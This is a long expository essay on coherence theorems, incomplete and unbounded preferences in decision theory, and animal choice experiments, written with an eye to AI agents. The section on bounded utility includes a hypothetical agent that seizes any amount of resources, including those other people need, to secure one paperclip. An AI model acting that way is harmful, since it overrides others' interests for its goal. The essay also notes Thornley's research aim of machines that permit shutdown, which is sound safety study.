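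Gustafsson had already considered a similar approach, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He accepts that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it is irrational to deviate without such a preference. Once the graduate has given up A, it is no longer available, and Gustafsson sees no reason why a lost option should count against A−.

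Gustafsson's objection has more force against a claim about rationality than against Thornley's claim. Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents must have complete preferences, so his argument only works if they are permitted to abandon the plan. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced machines will do. If the policy is easy to follow and prevents losses, a capable machine might follow it whether or not rationality requires it to. Following it may not be so easy, though, because the agent has to remember what it has turned down and check new options against it, and an agent acting in the world turns down many options every hour.

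Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a more general rule, which applies to whole plans. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences still allow, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage, and follows one of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction avoids dominated strategies, even when chance decides some of what happens.

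### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says the real argument behind his demonstrations is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that must decide how to act on what it observes without knowing which of several situations it is in. Roughly, the agent's policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the situations. Unlike the VNM theorem, this theorem is about dominated strategies and derives the probabilities from the agent's choices.

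Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that may not be fair. You pay $1, choose heads or tails, and get $3 back if you are right. You can also pass.

| Choice | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +$2 | −$1 |
| Bet on tails | −$1 | +$2 |
| Pass | $0 | $0 |

If you value each dollar equally, passing never maximises expected utility. It would have to be at least as good as betting on heads, which requires the probability of heads to be at most 1/3, and at least as good as betting on tails, which requires that probability to be at least 2/3. Yet neither bet dominates passing, because each might lose. Passing is dominated only if you can also choose your bet by tossing a fair coin of your own, which gives you an average of +$0.50 however the other coin lands. The theorem therefore requires such randomised choices and assumes that you value them by their average.

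The theorem also assumes, as Thornley and Shah agree, that the agent's preferences within each situation are already complete and transitive. The theorem is a strong argument when an agent already has a utility for every outcome and needs to know how to handle uncertainty, but it gives no reason to expect the graduate to acquire a preference between her two jobs.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the search for a decisive theorem misses the point. She argues that people who work on AI safety start from an interest in goal-directed systems, because they want machines to achieve goals and worry about machines with bad ones, so they need a mathematical theory of such systems. She counts the theorems as moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in this theory, because their assumptions match our intuitions about how to pursue a goal rationally. She gives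 more weight to the fields that grew out of expected utility, such as control theory, learning theory and game theory. Critics, she says, should show where this body of theory fails and offer a better alternative.

Kosoy's case is a good reason to keep using expected utility to study goal-directed systems, even if the model isn't exactly true. But it doesn't establish that any particular machine will have complete preferences.

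### Would an agent gain by filling its gaps?

An inconsistent agent can get less of what it wants even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving the most lives with a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $3 million on a treatment that costs $600,000 per life saved and turns down one that costs $500,000. He saves five people when he could have saved six. To avoid such losses, he has to act as if a life had a consistent price, even if he would never name one.

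The same goes for trade-offs between patients. Suppose the administrator saves two children instead of eight old people, and on two other occasions saves two old people instead of one child. If he had made the opposite choice each time, he would have saved the same number of children and four more old people. Yet if he has preferential gaps between old and young patients, he might find each decision he made acceptable.

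The AI researcher John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. In "Why Subagents?", he treats an agent with preferential gaps as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. He compares the committee to a financial market. An idealised market wastes nothing, but in general no single utility function describes it, because its traders have different aims. On this view, an agent can avoid waste without being an expected-utility maximiser.

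In "Why Not Subagents?", written with David Lorell, he argues that the members would do better to make a deal. Imagine that two trustees run the hospital, one of whom cares only about children and the other only about old people. One of two proposals will arrive, each with a probability of 1/2. The first would save three more children and one fewer old person. The second would save three more old people and one fewer child. If each trustee vetoes whatever harms her own group, the hospital rejects both. If they agree in advance to accept whichever arrives, each can expect her group to gain

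½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 life.

Both trustees prefer this agreement to their vetoes, so rejecting both proposals is a dominated strategy. By accepting both, they act as if one child were worth some fixed number of old people, k. Accepting the first proposal makes sense if k is more than 1/3, and accepting the second makes sense if k is less than 3. Rejecting both would make sense only if k were at most 1/3 and at least 3, which is impossible.

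This is a problem for an agent that stays put whenever it has no preference. But the trustees can avoid it without adopting a value of k, by agreeing on a plan before the proposal arrives and carrying it out afterwards. Under Petersen's rule, an agent with the same gaps could do this without acting against its preferences, since it has no preference between either proposal and leaving things as they are. It has several plans to choose from. Accepting only the first proposal is also undominated, because it gives the children an expected gain of 1.5 lives and the old people an expected loss of 0.5. An agent with gaps could choose either plan, but an agent with complete preferences could do so only if it were indifferent between them.

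### Does the agent end up behaving as if complete?

An agent that follows Thornley's policy loses some freedom with each choice. Suppose the graduate takes the orchestra job and turns down the law job with a £300 bonus. After that, she will not accept the law job with a smaller bonus. If she later turns it down with a £500 bonus, she will not accept it with less than £500. Someone who met her only then might conclude that the orchestra job is worth at least £500 more to her than the law job.

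A twin with exactly the same preferences might keep the law job and turn down the orchestra job with an extra £500. She would then appear to value the law job more. Each twin's later choices may fit a complete utility function, but the two functions differ, and neither predicts what the other twin will do or what either would have done with a fresh start. By the standard of the last section, such a function represents an agent faithfully only for the later choices in one history.

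The gap would show up if she made each choice many times, starting fresh each time. Suppose the graduate picks between the jobs at random whenever she has no preference. She chooses the orchestra over the law job half the time, with or without the law firm's bonus, but she always chooses the law job with a bonus over the same job without one. The Boltzmann rule can't fit this pattern. Under that rule, she would choose the orchestra half the time in both cases only if both versions of the law job had the same utility as the orchestra, and she would then be equally likely to choose either version.

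Petersen also asks whether his rule would gradually complete an agent's preferences. He argues that it wouldn't if the agent knows which choices it may face, because following one acceptable plan doesn't make the others less acceptable. If the agent doesn't know this, its past choices can restrict its later ones, and he proves limits on how much they can do so. The question matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build machines that let people shut them down.

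### What exploitation shows

How much an actual agent loses to a money pump depends on whether anyone makes it the necessary series of offers. The dean has to know the professor's preferences, control which posts are available and keep him trading. Gustafsson acknowledges evidence that people don't let others pump them continuously. He doesn't count this against his conclusion, which is about what is rational, and someone who revises her preferences to avoid a loss seems to have learned that her old ones were irrational. But predictions about real agents should take into account that they can avoid the loss without satisfying every axiom. The professor could change one preference or refuse to deal with the dean again.

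Satisfying the axioms isn't enough to prevent losses either. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers, each of which gives the agent a little more money than the last. If the agent accepts all of them, it has to give everything back and pay a fee. An agent that prefers more money to less and judges each offer separately accepts every one and ends up poorer. It can avoid the loss only by looking ahead, which also protects Thornley's agent.

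Avoiding losses can cost more than the losses themselves. If an agent meets a £20 money pump once in a thousand trades, its inconsistency costs it an average of 2p per trade. Checking every trade against all its other preferences would be a waste if each check cost 5p. A hospital makes thousands of decisions that draw on the same budget, so its inconsistencies lose lives every year even if nobody exploits them, whereas the graduate may choose a career only once. The gains from coherence should therefore be greatest where an agent makes many trades in the same resource, and an agent could get most of them by being consistent only in those areas. As AI Impacts points out, the argument has no force for something without preferences that its own choices could frustrate.

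## Can a coherent agent's utility be unbounded?

The VNM axioms let an agent's utilities rise without limit if there is always a better outcome. The basic theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes, so an agent that values every dollar equally can rank them all by their average prize, which is always finite, and satisfy the four axioms. If a lottery has infinitely many prizes, the average may not be finite.

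### The St. Petersburg lottery

Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the agent gets an outcome with a utility of 2ⁿ. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg lottery. If an agent's utility has no ceiling, we can always construct such a lottery for it, because there is no n for which the prizes run out.

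Now suppose a second coin flip decides whether the agent plays the lottery or gets nothing, which has a utility of 0. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this half chance has the same expected utility as the lottery itself. But independence requires the agent to strictly prefer the lottery. The lottery is equivalent to a 50-50 gamble between itself and itself, and the half chance replaces one of those two outcomes with nothing, which the agent likes less than the lottery.

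A coherent agent can't give the lottery a finite value either. Suppose we cut it off after n tosses, so that the agent gets nothing if no head has come by then. The shortened lottery has finitely many prizes and is worth exactly n. The full lottery pays at least as much in every case and more in some, so it must be worth more than n. Since this is true for every n, no finite value is high enough.

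An infinite value violates continuity, which requires some chance of the lottery to be exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 1. Even a one-in-a-million chance is better than that outcome, because it would be worth 2 even if the lottery were cut off after two million tosses.

A ceiling on utility keeps expected utility from being infinite, because an average can't exceed the highest possible value. The agent also needs a floor, since a lottery with a 1/2ⁿ chance of losing 2ⁿ units of utility, for every positive whole number n, has an expected utility of minus infinity. The heating controller whose utility is minus the square of its error has a ceiling but no floor, so its expected utility can still be minus infinity.

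### Savage's axioms imply a bound

Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and its axioms rule out unbounded utility. The standard reference is Peter Fishburn's textbook *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970). According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Savage did not foresee that his axioms required utility to be bounded, and he and Fishburn discovered this only after he had published them.

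We can derive the contradiction from two of the axioms. The sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence, implies that improving what a bet pays in one possible event improves the bet. Another axiom, P7, implies that if an agent prefers bet A to every possible prize of bet B, it must not prefer B to A. Suppose we change the St. Petersburg lottery so that it pays 4 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads. By the sure-thing principle, the agent prefers the new version to the original. But the agent also prefers the original to any single prize, including every prize in the new version, so P7 forbids it from preferring the new version.

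Wakker attributes the bound on utility in Savage's theorem to completeness, the requirement that the agent rank all possible bets, while other writers mostly attributed it to P7 and another technical axiom. With unbounded utility, some bets have infinite expectations. Wakker proves a version of the theorem that relaxes only completeness. His agent ranks bets with finite expected utility, which can include bets with infinitely many prizes. For example, a lottery that pays 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 2/3ⁿ has an expected utility of 4. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) had already given axioms of this kind for lotteries with known probabilities.

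### A lottery that is better than itself

Perhaps the fault lies with the requirement that preferences fit a utility function at all. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without a utility function, completeness or transitivity. He makes three assumptions about preferences between lotteries:

- If the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't also prefer B to A.
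- There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means the agent prefers a half chance of the next outcome, and otherwise some fixed baseline, to the present outcome for certain.
- Replacing every part of a mixture with something better makes the whole mixture better, even if it has infinitely many parts. Christiano calls this dominance.

Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If we replace each prize with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing, each replacement is an improvement, since a half chance of 1 is better than 0, a half chance of 3 is better than 1, and so on. By dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one. But the chance of winning 1 is now half of ½, or ¼, the chance of winning 3 is half of ¼, or ⅛, and so on. These are the probabilities we started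 with, so the lottery is better than itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, Christiano needs only a weaker form of dominance. Let the prizes be +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives

+0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875, …

If we group these in pairs from the start, every pair is negative, so the lottery is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing. If we leave the first prize on its own and pair the rest, every group is positive, so the same lottery is a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. An agent that ranks a mixture below nothing when all its parts are worse than nothing, and above nothing when they are all better, would have to rank this lottery both below and above nothing, which is a contradiction.

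Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utility the easiest solution, but he notes that people may not be able to choose what they care about. An agent could instead treat all lotteries with infinite value as incomparable, but it would then have no reason to prefer a St. Petersburg lottery that always pays a dollar more than the original. It could also ignore very small probabilities, but then dominance can fail even for finite mixtures, because combining lotteries can push an outcome's probability below the threshold. He thinks the most appealing option for people committed to unbounded utility may be to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty.

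### Paying for nothing

Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* how unbounded utility can lead to the kind of loss that money pumps cause. Lin values every dollar equally and has a St. Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars. Someone across town offers her $100 plus another such ticket, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for hers. The trip costs $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She still doesn't know what her own ticket has won, and she values it above any finite sum, so she refuses to swap it for $116. She goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had won, so she should have stayed at home.

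With foresight, Lin would have stayed home, but Russell and Isaacs give another version in which an agent with foresight still loses money. The other ticket-holder will visit Lin unless she pays $50 to prevent it. If he visits, he will tell her what her ticket has won, then offer to trade his unresolved ticket for hers plus $100. She knows she would accept, because her ticket will have won only a finite sum, so she pays the $50 to avoid the trade. She would have been better off letting him visit and keeping her ticket.

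Lin could also avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only her choice of plan. Their complaint is reasonable for a theory of rational choice, but a machine might still be built to stick to its plans, as with the policy Thornley proposed for agents with preferential gaps.

Russell and Isaacs attribute Lin's losses to a violation of countable independence, which extends independence to mixtures with infinitely many parts. They argue that anyone who accepts ordinary independence because it prevents dominated strategies should accept the extension for the same reason. Using a theorem from Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, they show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when they fit either a bounded utility function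 or a sequence of bounded utility functions in which each one only breaks ties left by those before it. For example, Maggie always chooses the larger chance of going to the aquarium and considers her chance of going to the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate continuity, because no chance of the aquarium is exactly as good to her as a certain trip to the park. An agent that satisfies all four VNM axioms, including continuity, therefore needs a single bounded utility function to satisfy countable independence.

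They are not sure what to make of their result. They see nothing obviously wrong with a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. Yet he could suffer the same losses as Lin.

### Can an agent avoid the infinite lotteries?

Several commenters on Christiano's essay reply that an agent doesn't need preferences over every infinite lottery. If all its options have finite expected utility, it can maximise an unbounded function without running into these contradictions. New evidence can't make a finite expectation infinite either, because learning something that had a probability of 1% can multiply an expected gain by at most 100.

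But this requires the agent to believe that extremely good outcomes are extremely unlikely. If it assigns even a one-in-a-billion chance to playing the St. Petersburg lottery tomorrow, every action that leaves this chance open has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between going to work and staying in bed.

Whether the agent can rule out such a chance depends on how it forms its beliefs. Under the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule for learning from evidence, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its initial probability. A number m takes about log₂ m bits to write down, so the hypothesis that the universe contains m happy people has a probability of at least roughly 1/m. If each happy person adds 1 to utility, the hypothesis contributes at least about m × 1/m = 1 to expected utility. There are infinitely many such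 hypotheses, so expected utility is infinite. The note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that a similar problem arises for any unbounded utility function that provably assigns large enough utilities to some describable universes.

An agent could use a different prior, or consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano finds the second option hard to reconcile with unbounded utility. If a person might face any of infinitely many decisions in her life, her parents' choices about how to raise her already had infinitely many possible outcomes.

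An agent could also give up the principle that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that St. Petersburg lotteries can force this. Suppose Lin's St. Petersburg ticket pays X dollars. An independent coin toss determines the payments from two more tickets:

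| Coin | Ticket Y | Ticket Z |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2X | $2 |
| Tails | $2 | 2X |

Y and Z each have a ½ chance of paying $2, a ¼ chance of paying $4, and so on, just like Lin's ticket. But together they always pay 2X + $2, which is $2 more than two copies of her ticket. If she is indifferent between Y, Z and her own ticket, she seems committed to valuing a guaranteed $2 at nothing. To avoid this, she would have to prefer one of the three to another, even though all three have the same payoff probabilities and so count as the same lottery in the VNM framework.

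### The price of a ceiling

Bounded utility avoids these problems, but it can make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is

u(x) = x/(x + 100).

A sure $1,000 has a utility of about 0.909, while a 90% chance of $1 million has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.900. The agent refuses the gamble and would refuse it however large the prize. The agent becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, and would choose a certain $1 million over a 99.99% chance of all the money in the world.

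Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that the alternative is also hard to accept. In their story, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again reduced by 0.1% of its current value. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and seems worth taking. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, having had less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

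They show that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a timid theory, an agent should sometimes refuse a trade like the devil's, however much the prize increases. Under a reckless theory, an agent should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must violate transitivity, because under it the agent should accept every trade but should not exchange the first ticket for the last. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility is bounded above and reckless if it isn't.

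Recklessness is also called fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism to include the corresponding view about harm, that a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than the certainty of any given bad outcome.

Timidity also has odd consequences when the original prize is unlikely. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A second ticket is equally likely to win, but a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives 1% of the time. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller prize by one life. After 1,000 changes in total, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent that prefers the original ticket must object to at least one of these changes, although each makes the likely prize ten times larger and risks at most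 one life.

A ceiling can also make an agent's choices depend on events it can't affect. Suppose x in the formula above is the total number of happy people in the universe, and the agent can create 100 for certain or take an even chance of creating 300 or none. If nobody else exists, the sure option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375, so it creates 100 people. If 900 happy people already live in a distant galaxy, the sure option is worth about 0.909 and the gamble about 0.912, so it gambles. Beckstead and Thomas argue that distant events shouldn't matter this much, and they construct more extreme cases for any timid theory.

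These are serious problems for a theory of what is good, particularly when the good is other people's lives. They matter less for describing how an animal or machine actually chooses, because an animal or machine may value things in ways that philosophers would find strange.

An agent whose utility has a ceiling can still take long shots. The ceiling only sets a minimum chance of winning, below which the agent won't give up a given sure gain. If the best possible outcome is a trillion times as good as a sure gain, the agent will give up that gain for a two-in-a-trillion chance of the best outcome. In practice, a very high ceiling may be hard to distinguish from no ceiling.

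### Bounded utility does not imply mild behaviour

A ceiling on utility affects how an agent gambles, whether natural selection produced the ceiling or a designer added it to make an AI system risk-averse. It need not limit how much the agent wants or what the agent does to get it. The agent with utility x/(x + 100) still prefers more money to less, so if money is free and safe to collect, it will collect as much as an agent with unbounded utility would.

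Even a satiable goal can lead to extreme behaviour. Suppose an agent wants only one paperclip. Its utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. It makes one and is 99% sure that it will survive. Making spares, hiring guards and installing cameras could raise this to 99.9%, which would increase the agent's expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. Nothing else has any value to the agent, so it will use any amount of resources to gain this increase, including resources that other people need, and it can then try to reach 99.99%.

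A ceiling on utility does not by itself make the agent stop, however small the remaining gains are. The size of a utility difference means something only in comparison with other differences, and we could rescale this agent's utilities to run from 0 to a billion without changing any of its choices. It will stop only if it also values something else, such as the resources it uses. Suppose that each tenfold reduction in the risk of failure uses resources worth 0.001 to the agent. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of success gains 0.009, which is more than the resources are worth, but going on to 99.99% gains only 0.0009, which is less, so the agent stops at 99.9%.

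An agent near its maximum utility may also focus on unlikely scenarios. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historical records describe an equally happy past. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the maximum value, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore choose instead a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are wrong and the past was terrible. The paperclip agent similarly devotes all its resources to the 1% of cases in which its paperclip might not survive.

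### What "unbounded utility" can mean

Saying that an agent has a single unbounded utility could mean that it always wants more of something, which is compatible with a ceiling on its utility. It could also mean that the agent's utilities for finite lotteries have no upper limit. This is compatible with all four VNM axioms but doesn't determine how the agent ranks infinite lotteries.

No agent can rank every infinite lottery by one unbounded utility function and still satisfy independence, continuity and dominance. An agent with unbounded utility must either leave some lotteries unranked, as Wakker allows, or violate one of these conditions when it ranks them. Either way, it is consistent only in a limited range of situations. An agent that has to choose among all infinite lotteries can therefore be fully consistent only if its utility is bounded.

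Observation alone can't establish that an agent's utility is unbounded. Any finite record of choices that fits an unbounded utility function also fits a bounded one that levels off just above the largest prize offered.

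## Do animals and people choose as the axioms require?

Even a short record of choices can show that no utility function fits an agent, provided that researchers decide in advance what counts as an outcome. No record can show that an agent's utility is unbounded. Biologists, psychologists and economists have looked for choices that no utility function fits in organisms ranging from slime moulds to people. Each experiment tests only one or two conditions, and hardly any test completeness, because researchers usually count whatever the subject picks as its preference.

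### A third option that should not matter

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It creeps towards food and away from bright light, which damages it. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered slime moulds one patch with 3% oatmeal in the dark and another with 5% oatmeal under a bright light. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds chose each patch equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a patch with 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is plainly worse than the 3% patch. The slime moulds largely ignored it, but about 80% of them then chose the 3% patch and about 20% chose the 5% patch.

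Researchers call the inferior third option a decoy and use it to test independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. All four VNM axioms assume this condition, because the relation L ≽ M is defined without reference to other options, so one ranking applies to every set of options. The similarly named independence axiom is a different condition, which concerns lotteries that share a component.

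Noise doesn't explain the result either. In a random utility model, a new option can take choices away from the old ones but can't make any of them more popular. Bateson (2002) calls this property regularity. The slime mould violates it, because the 3% patch's share of choices rose from about half to 80% when a new option was added.

When Latty and Beekman offered the foods in pairs, the same slime mould did rank them in a consistent order, as transitivity requires. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, reports that they also consistently pick the better of two options that differ only in food concentration, temperature or light. The decoy changed their choices when they had to trade food against light.

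*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith) reports that adding an option also changed the relative preferences of both species. Hemingway (2021) lists similar findings in frogs and fish, but adds that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood. However, *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new nest do not show this effect in some situations.

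### Worms on a budget

Economists have a test that checks many choices against each other at once. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend each day. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and she buys three oranges and two apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two oranges and three apples.

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for $7 and spent the last dollar on another apple. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for $7, so she must also prefer Tuesday's to Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

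The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of choices. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits them all. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. The shopper scores 7/8 because her choices stop contradicting each other if we allow her to waste an eighth of her budget. GARP mainly tests transitivity. When the goods are certain, it can't test independence or continuity.

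Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied the test to a worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm at the boundary between two streams of liquid, one carrying a more nutritious bacterium than the other. The worm could move its head into either stream, and electrodes recorded each contraction of its throat as it swallowed. The researchers treated these contractions as money. Diluting a food raised its price, because the worm then needed more contractions to swallow the same number of bacteria.

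The experiment tested 203 worms, 104 with previous experience of both foods and 99 without, at seven combinations of food concentrations, which served as prices. Worms ate more of a food when it was more concentrated, and they used most of their feeding contractions on the less nutritious food when the other was dilute enough. Neither group's average choices violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

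Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed this test 87% of the time. With a standard set of 11 budgets, random choice would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that real worms would pass the 11-budget test at least 98% of the time, but they based this on a curve fitted to the seven budgets and did not run the experiment.

Each worm also faced only one combination of prices, so that it wouldn't fill up during the experiment. The result therefore applies to the worms' average behavior, which can be consistent even if no individual worm's behavior is. Similarly, a town's total spending on bread can respond smoothly to its price while individual households buy erratically.

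Katzen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments on worms gave mixed results. Worms' choices between pairs of attractive odours were mostly transitive, and adding a third odour usually didn't affect their choice, but both patterns had a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices in worms to individual sensory neurons.

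### Circles in bees and jays

In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir let honeybees choose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Waite (2001) reports in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* that some of the bees had intransitive preferences.

Waite offered gray jays, which store food for later, a choice between raisins placed in tubes. Option a was one raisin a short way in, option b was two raisins farther in, and option c was three raisins farther still. The birds presumably felt in more danger the deeper they went into a tube. Birds that favoured a over b and b over c did not favour a over c. Waite concluded that a was apparently worth less to them when the alternative was c than when it was b.

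According to Bateson, the bees and the jays violated both strong stochastic transitivity, which many models with one set of utilities imply, and a weaker version. The weaker version requires only that if an agent picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it also picks a over c at least half the time.

Starlings did better in another experiment by Bateson (2002), in which the options were lotteries that yielded a constant, moderately variable or highly variable number of food pellets. Overall, the birds violated neither transitivity nor regularity. But they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when all three options were available. This is inconsistent with the Boltzmann rule, under which the ratio of two options' choice probabilities never depends on a third option.

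### Hungry birds and sated birds

Preferences can look circular when only the chooser's state has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the same thing was happening in animal experiments. Researchers can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn by trying them, and what they eat while learning affects how hungry they are.

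Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2003), in *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds*, tested whether the birds value each flower on its own or in comparison with the others, and found that adding a third flower changed their choices. In a similar experiment, hummingbirds chose between 15 microlitres of a 40% sugar solution and 45 microlitres of a 30% solution. They preferred the 45-microlitre option more strongly when the researchers added a flower with 10 microlitres of a 35% solution.

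According to Schuck-Paim and colleagues, these flowers supply energy at 81.9, 92.0 and 59.5 joules per second. The birds made about a fifth of their visits to the third flower. If they divided the rest equally between the other two, their average intake would have fallen from about 87 to about 81 joules per second. Hungrier birds may simply have had more reason to choose the richest flower.

Researchers tested the idea on starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. Two decoys each gave 0.25 units per second, but one was larger and slower than the other. Because a fixed one-minute pause separated feeding opportunities, birds trained with the larger decoy ate more overall.

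In the first experiment, the researchers used no decoys but gave the birds extra food to imitate each decoy's effect on their intake. The birds that ate less preferred the larger, slower meal more strongly. In the second experiment, six birds trained with each decoy in turn and showed a similar shift (p = 0.06). Some comparisons between the two treatments also showed apparent violations of regularity. When the researchers used extra food to equalise intake for another six birds, the decoys made no detectable difference.

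With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed a small decoy effect. The first experiment is more persuasive because it produced the shift by changing the birds' intake alone. Schuck-Paim and colleagues also compared choices with and without a decoy while keeping the training the same, and found no significant difference. If the birds had been valuing meals by comparison, the decoy should have changed their choices.

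Hunger may also explain the results of another experiment on gray jays. One group first chose between one raisin and three, while the other chose between two single raisins. The second group was then more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. By then, its birds had collected an average of 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the first group. This experiment is separate from the one in which Waite found circular preferences. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency in its choices.

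The choices of female túngara frogs are harder to explain by hunger, because hearing a mating call doesn't change how hungry a frog is. In 2015 Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan found that adding a third call could reverse a female's preference between two others.

Recent experiments with phantom decoys, options that an animal can perceive but can't have, also make hunger a less likely explanation, because the animal can't eat the decoy. *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment* (Jarvis et al., 2026) reports the first evidence that such decoys change what free-ranging animals choose in natural environments. The effect can be weak, though. In *To eat, or not to eat*, a phantom decoy made wild swamp wallabies more likely to investigate the available food in both trials, but shifted their choice of food only slightly, and in only one trial.

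### When does a state belong in the outcome?

We can allow for hunger by replacing u(x) with u(x, s), where x is the food and s is the animal's state, such as how much it has eaten in the past hour. An animal can then be VNM-coherent in every state even if its choices appear cyclic when we combine records from different states.

If we can define s however we like, we risk explaining away any violation of the axioms. For example, if s stands for "a decoy is present", a utility function fits the slime mould's choices perfectly. The same move made the car buyer's circular preferences look consistent.

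The starling experiment shows how to avoid this. The researchers defined the state independently of the choices it was meant to explain, and they could change it directly. When they changed it without a decoy, the shift still appeared, and when they used a decoy but held the state constant, the shift disappeared. The explanation could have failed either test. It also predicts new choices, since anything else that makes the starlings eat less should have the same effect.

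A decoy can be a legitimate part of the state if it gives the animal information. Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention a guest who takes an apple from a basket with equal numbers of apples and mangoes, but a mango when there are many mangoes and only one apple, because taking the last fruit of a kind is rude. A poor source of food that will still be there tomorrow gives an animal a fallback, so it can take more risks today. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* suggests that mice respond to unavailable food because it is a sign of missed opportunities.

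Such explanations need the same kind of test as the hunger explanation. Researchers could give the animal the information without the decoy, or teach it over many trials that the decoy's presence predicts nothing. If the decoy still shifts its choices, information no longer explains the shift well.

### Monkeys, juice and gambles

Some of the best evidence for consistent choice comes from rhesus monkeys. In 2017 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz offered monkeys pairs of bundles, each containing two liquids. They reduced one liquid in a bundle and increased the other until the monkey chose the new bundle as often as the original. Repeating this gave them indifference curves, lines connecting bundles that the monkey liked equally.

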